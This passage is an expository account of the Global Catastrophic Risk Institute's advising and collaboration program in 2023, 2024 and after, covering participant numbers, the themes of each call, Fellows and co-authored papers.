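### A different kind of call in 2023

Two of the people who had run the program then left, Andrea Owe at the end of 2022 and McKenna Fitzgerald in January 2023. Fitzgerald had joined in 2020 and risen to deputy director (Baum, 2023, *August 2023 Newsletter*). Baum took over the program's emails from her. Only he and Tony Barrett, the two founders, remained on the team.

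In 2020 and 2021, GCRI had listed research projects that people could join. For the fifth round, GCRI listed five themes, most of which described people it wanted to help:

- **Diversity and inclusion.** GCRI wanted to help people from underrepresented groups advance in the field, and to meet others who wanted to do the same. The subject had become awkward for GCRI itself, since the two departures had left a team made up only of white men.
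- **AI governance.** GCRI offered support to people who wanted to move into the subject and to those already working in it. It welcomed computer scientists as well as people with a background in governance.
- **AI politics.** Some people strongly oppose work on catastrophic AI risk, and some object to discussing the risk at all. GCRI wanted to help those who had to deal with this opposition in their work.
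- **Public scholarship.** GCRI wanted more people to explain global catastrophic risk and its possible solutions to the public, in writing, audio or video.
- **Students and early-career professionals.** This theme covered the general career advice that GCRI had given since 2019.

The 2023 call still allowed for "more extensive project work" but did not repeat the previous year's offer of funding for collaborators. The new format suited a team of two because talking to someone about AI politics might take an hour, while supervising a newcomer's research could take months.

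The round ran from August 14 to October 10, again with Irlam's support. GCRI heard from 44 people who answered the call and another six who wrote separately (GCRI, 2023). It spoke to 43 of these 50 people, a much larger share than in 2022, and held 44 one-on-one advising calls.

GCRI had planned to emphasize group conversations, and it held three group calls for networking and discussion. This was fewer than the eight group sessions and calls it reported for 2019, when its staff was larger.

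Introductions rose to 54, the most GCRI has reported for any round. That is more than one for each person it spoke to, compared with fewer than one for every two people in 2022. GCRI did not explain the increase. The group calls may have helped by bringing together people with related interests, or Baum may have known more people to introduce participants to.

About half of the participants focused on AI governance. GCRI attributed this interest partly to the recent prominence of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GCRI had also asked for people interested in AI governance, which partly explains the figure. The other participants had varied interests, including legal questions and the study of extremists who might try to cause a global catastrophe. Respondents lived in 15 countries, about half of them in the United States or the United Kingdom.

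### The 2024 round

The sixth round was the smallest that GCRI has documented. It ran from September 22 to November 9, 2024, and drew 28 respondents (Baum, 2024, *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program*). GCRI spoke to 23 of them one-on-one, made 16 introductions, and reported no group calls.

Thirteen of the respondents lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the other 15 were spread across 11 countries, including Colombia, Nigeria and Serbia. Their interests included AI governance, biosecurity, climate change, international relations and public opinion about global catastrophic risk.

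The number of respondents fell from 73 in 2022 to 28 in 2024, but the rounds also became much shorter, so the fall may not reflect a collapse in interest. The 2022 round lasted almost five months, the 2023 round eight weeks and the 2024 round seven. GCRI received about 3.4 responses a week in 2022, 5.4 in 2023 (leaving out the six people who wrote separately) and 4.1 in 2024. These rates probably make the shorter rounds look more popular than they were, because people tend to answer a post soon after it appears. Even so, a longer round in 2024 would presumably have brought in more people.

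GCRI had less capacity for advising by then. Barrett left the core team late that year, and GCRI had considered disbanding. Baum spent much of 2024 trying to improve the institute's position, which he said included doing "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago".

In the annual report, Baum wrote that the round had given participants feedback, guidance and introductions, but he did not mention any of them joining a project. GCRI had named a funder in 2022 and 2023, but Baum did not name one in his summary of this round. Irlam may have stopped supporting the program, or Baum may have left the name out.

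### Papers with outside co-authors

Collaborations from these later rounds might appear in Baum's publication list. Apart from papers with Owe, a former staff member, the list has three research publications dated 2023 or later with co-authors from outside GCRI. None of those co-authors has a documented connection to the program.

One of the three, GCRI's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports a survey of 168 experts by a team that GCRI and Nemesys Insights led jointly. The paper's lead author, Gary Ackerman, had already written with Baum about lessons for AI from other risks. Another paper, written with Vanessa Adams, examined how China and Western Australia kept the spread of COVID-19 low. The third, on public health and nuclear winter, has the closest link to the program.

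Baum wrote that paper with Andreas Vilhelmsson, a researcher in occupational and environmental medicine at Lund University in Sweden. It appeared in the *Journal of Public Health Policy* in 2023. A large nuclear war could start fires that send smoke high into the atmosphere, blocking sunlight and cooling the planet. This nuclear winter could cause widespread hunger and disease, even in countries far from the fighting. Vilhelmsson and Baum argue that public health could do a lot to understand and reduce the harm but has so far done little. They set out an agenda for research and policy, though much of the response, such as finding other sources of food, would fall to people outside public health.

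Vilhelmsson was one of GCRI's four Fellows for 2022. GCRI wrote that the four included one participant from the 2021 round and one from the 2022 round, but did not say which. Vilhelmsson could have been either of them, or could have met Baum some other way. Baum had written about nuclear winter since at least 2015, and GCRI often publishes with established scholars, so the paper would fit that pattern even if Vilhelmsson never answered an open call.

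### The later Fellows

The Fellows for 2022 came from four countries and included both students and senior professionals. They worked on public health, nuclear war risk, misinformation and mapping scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI). As of July 2026, Baum's list had no paper from this period devoted to misinformation or AGI scenarios. Some of the work may have served a purpose other than publication, or the Fellows may have published it without him.

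GCRI named three Fellows for 2023. One was working with GCRI on the psychology of AI governance. The other two worked at new global catastrophic risk organizations, one in Africa and one in the Spanish-speaking world. GCRI described all three collaborations as ongoing. Its summary of the program's 2023 round doesn't mention any Fellows, so it doesn't show whether the three came through the program.

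The three Fellows for 2024 were also engaged in ongoing work, much of it aimed at connecting GCRI with other groups. Baum (2024), in *2024 GCRI Fellowship Program*, introduced them as follows:

- **Orlanda Gill**, in London, worked at British Pugwash and the Joseph Rotblat Trust, which promote international peace and security. Gill has a master's degree in national security studies and specializes in East Asia. She was working with GCRI on peace as a way to reduce global catastrophic risk, and on the field's development in Japan and South Korea.
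- **Stephen Shore**, in Atlanta, was a professor at Georgia State University, where he headed the Maurice R. Greenberg School of Risk Science. The school has long focused on insurance and was beginning to work on global catastrophic risk. Shore was helping GCRI build connections with the insurance industry and support undergraduate education.
- **Zakariyau Yusuf**, in Abuja, directed the Tech Governance Project, a new organization that works on the risks of emerging technologies in Africa. His background is in public health, with a focus on biosecurity. He was working with GCRI to improve the governance of these risks and expand the field in Africa.

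Baum did not say whether any of the three Fellows had taken part in the program. Some people who answered the 2024 call lived in the Fellows' countries, but this is weak evidence that the Fellows took part, especially for the United States and the United Kingdom.

The work with Shore matches advice Baum had given since 2021, when he encouraged newcomers to get to know catastrophe insurers. Yusuf's connection with Baum lasted beyond the fellowship year or led to a further role. In *Bio*, a profile from about 2026, Baum lists himself as a member of the Tech Governance Project's advisory board. A collaboration like this can matter without producing a paper, although its effects are harder for an outsider to check.

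Only two of the ten Fellows selected from 2022 to 2024 have a documented link to the program. Both were 2022 Fellows, but their names are not given. In 2021, ten of the twelve Fellows had taken part in the program. It may have become a less important source of collaborators, or GCRI may have stopped reporting how it met them.

### After 2024

No open call, summary or new class of Fellows has turned up for 2025 or 2026, but that doesn't show that the program ended. GCRI launched a new website after the 2024 round and said it would retire the old one, where it posted its earlier calls. A later announcement would most likely be on the new site. The program has also never had a fixed season, with calls opening in months as different as January and September.

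There may have been a seventh round in 2025. In his profile, Baum describes the program in the present tense as annual and says it has supported over 300 people "over seven years". The six documented rounds ran from 2019 to 2024, so a 2025 round would make seven. But he may have been counting the years since the program began rather than the rounds.

By GCRI's own counts, its staff interacted with or spoke to about 300 people in the first six rounds, counting returning participants more than once. Baum could therefore have reached his figure of 300 without a seventh round, particularly if he included people who only exchanged emails with GCRI.

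GCRI itself has remained active. In 2025 and 2026, Baum wrote a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk, and in March 2026 GCRI published a collection of expert articles on world peace. That August, Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a report on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk. He was therefore still collaborating with people outside the one-person core team, though he may not have met any of them through an open call.
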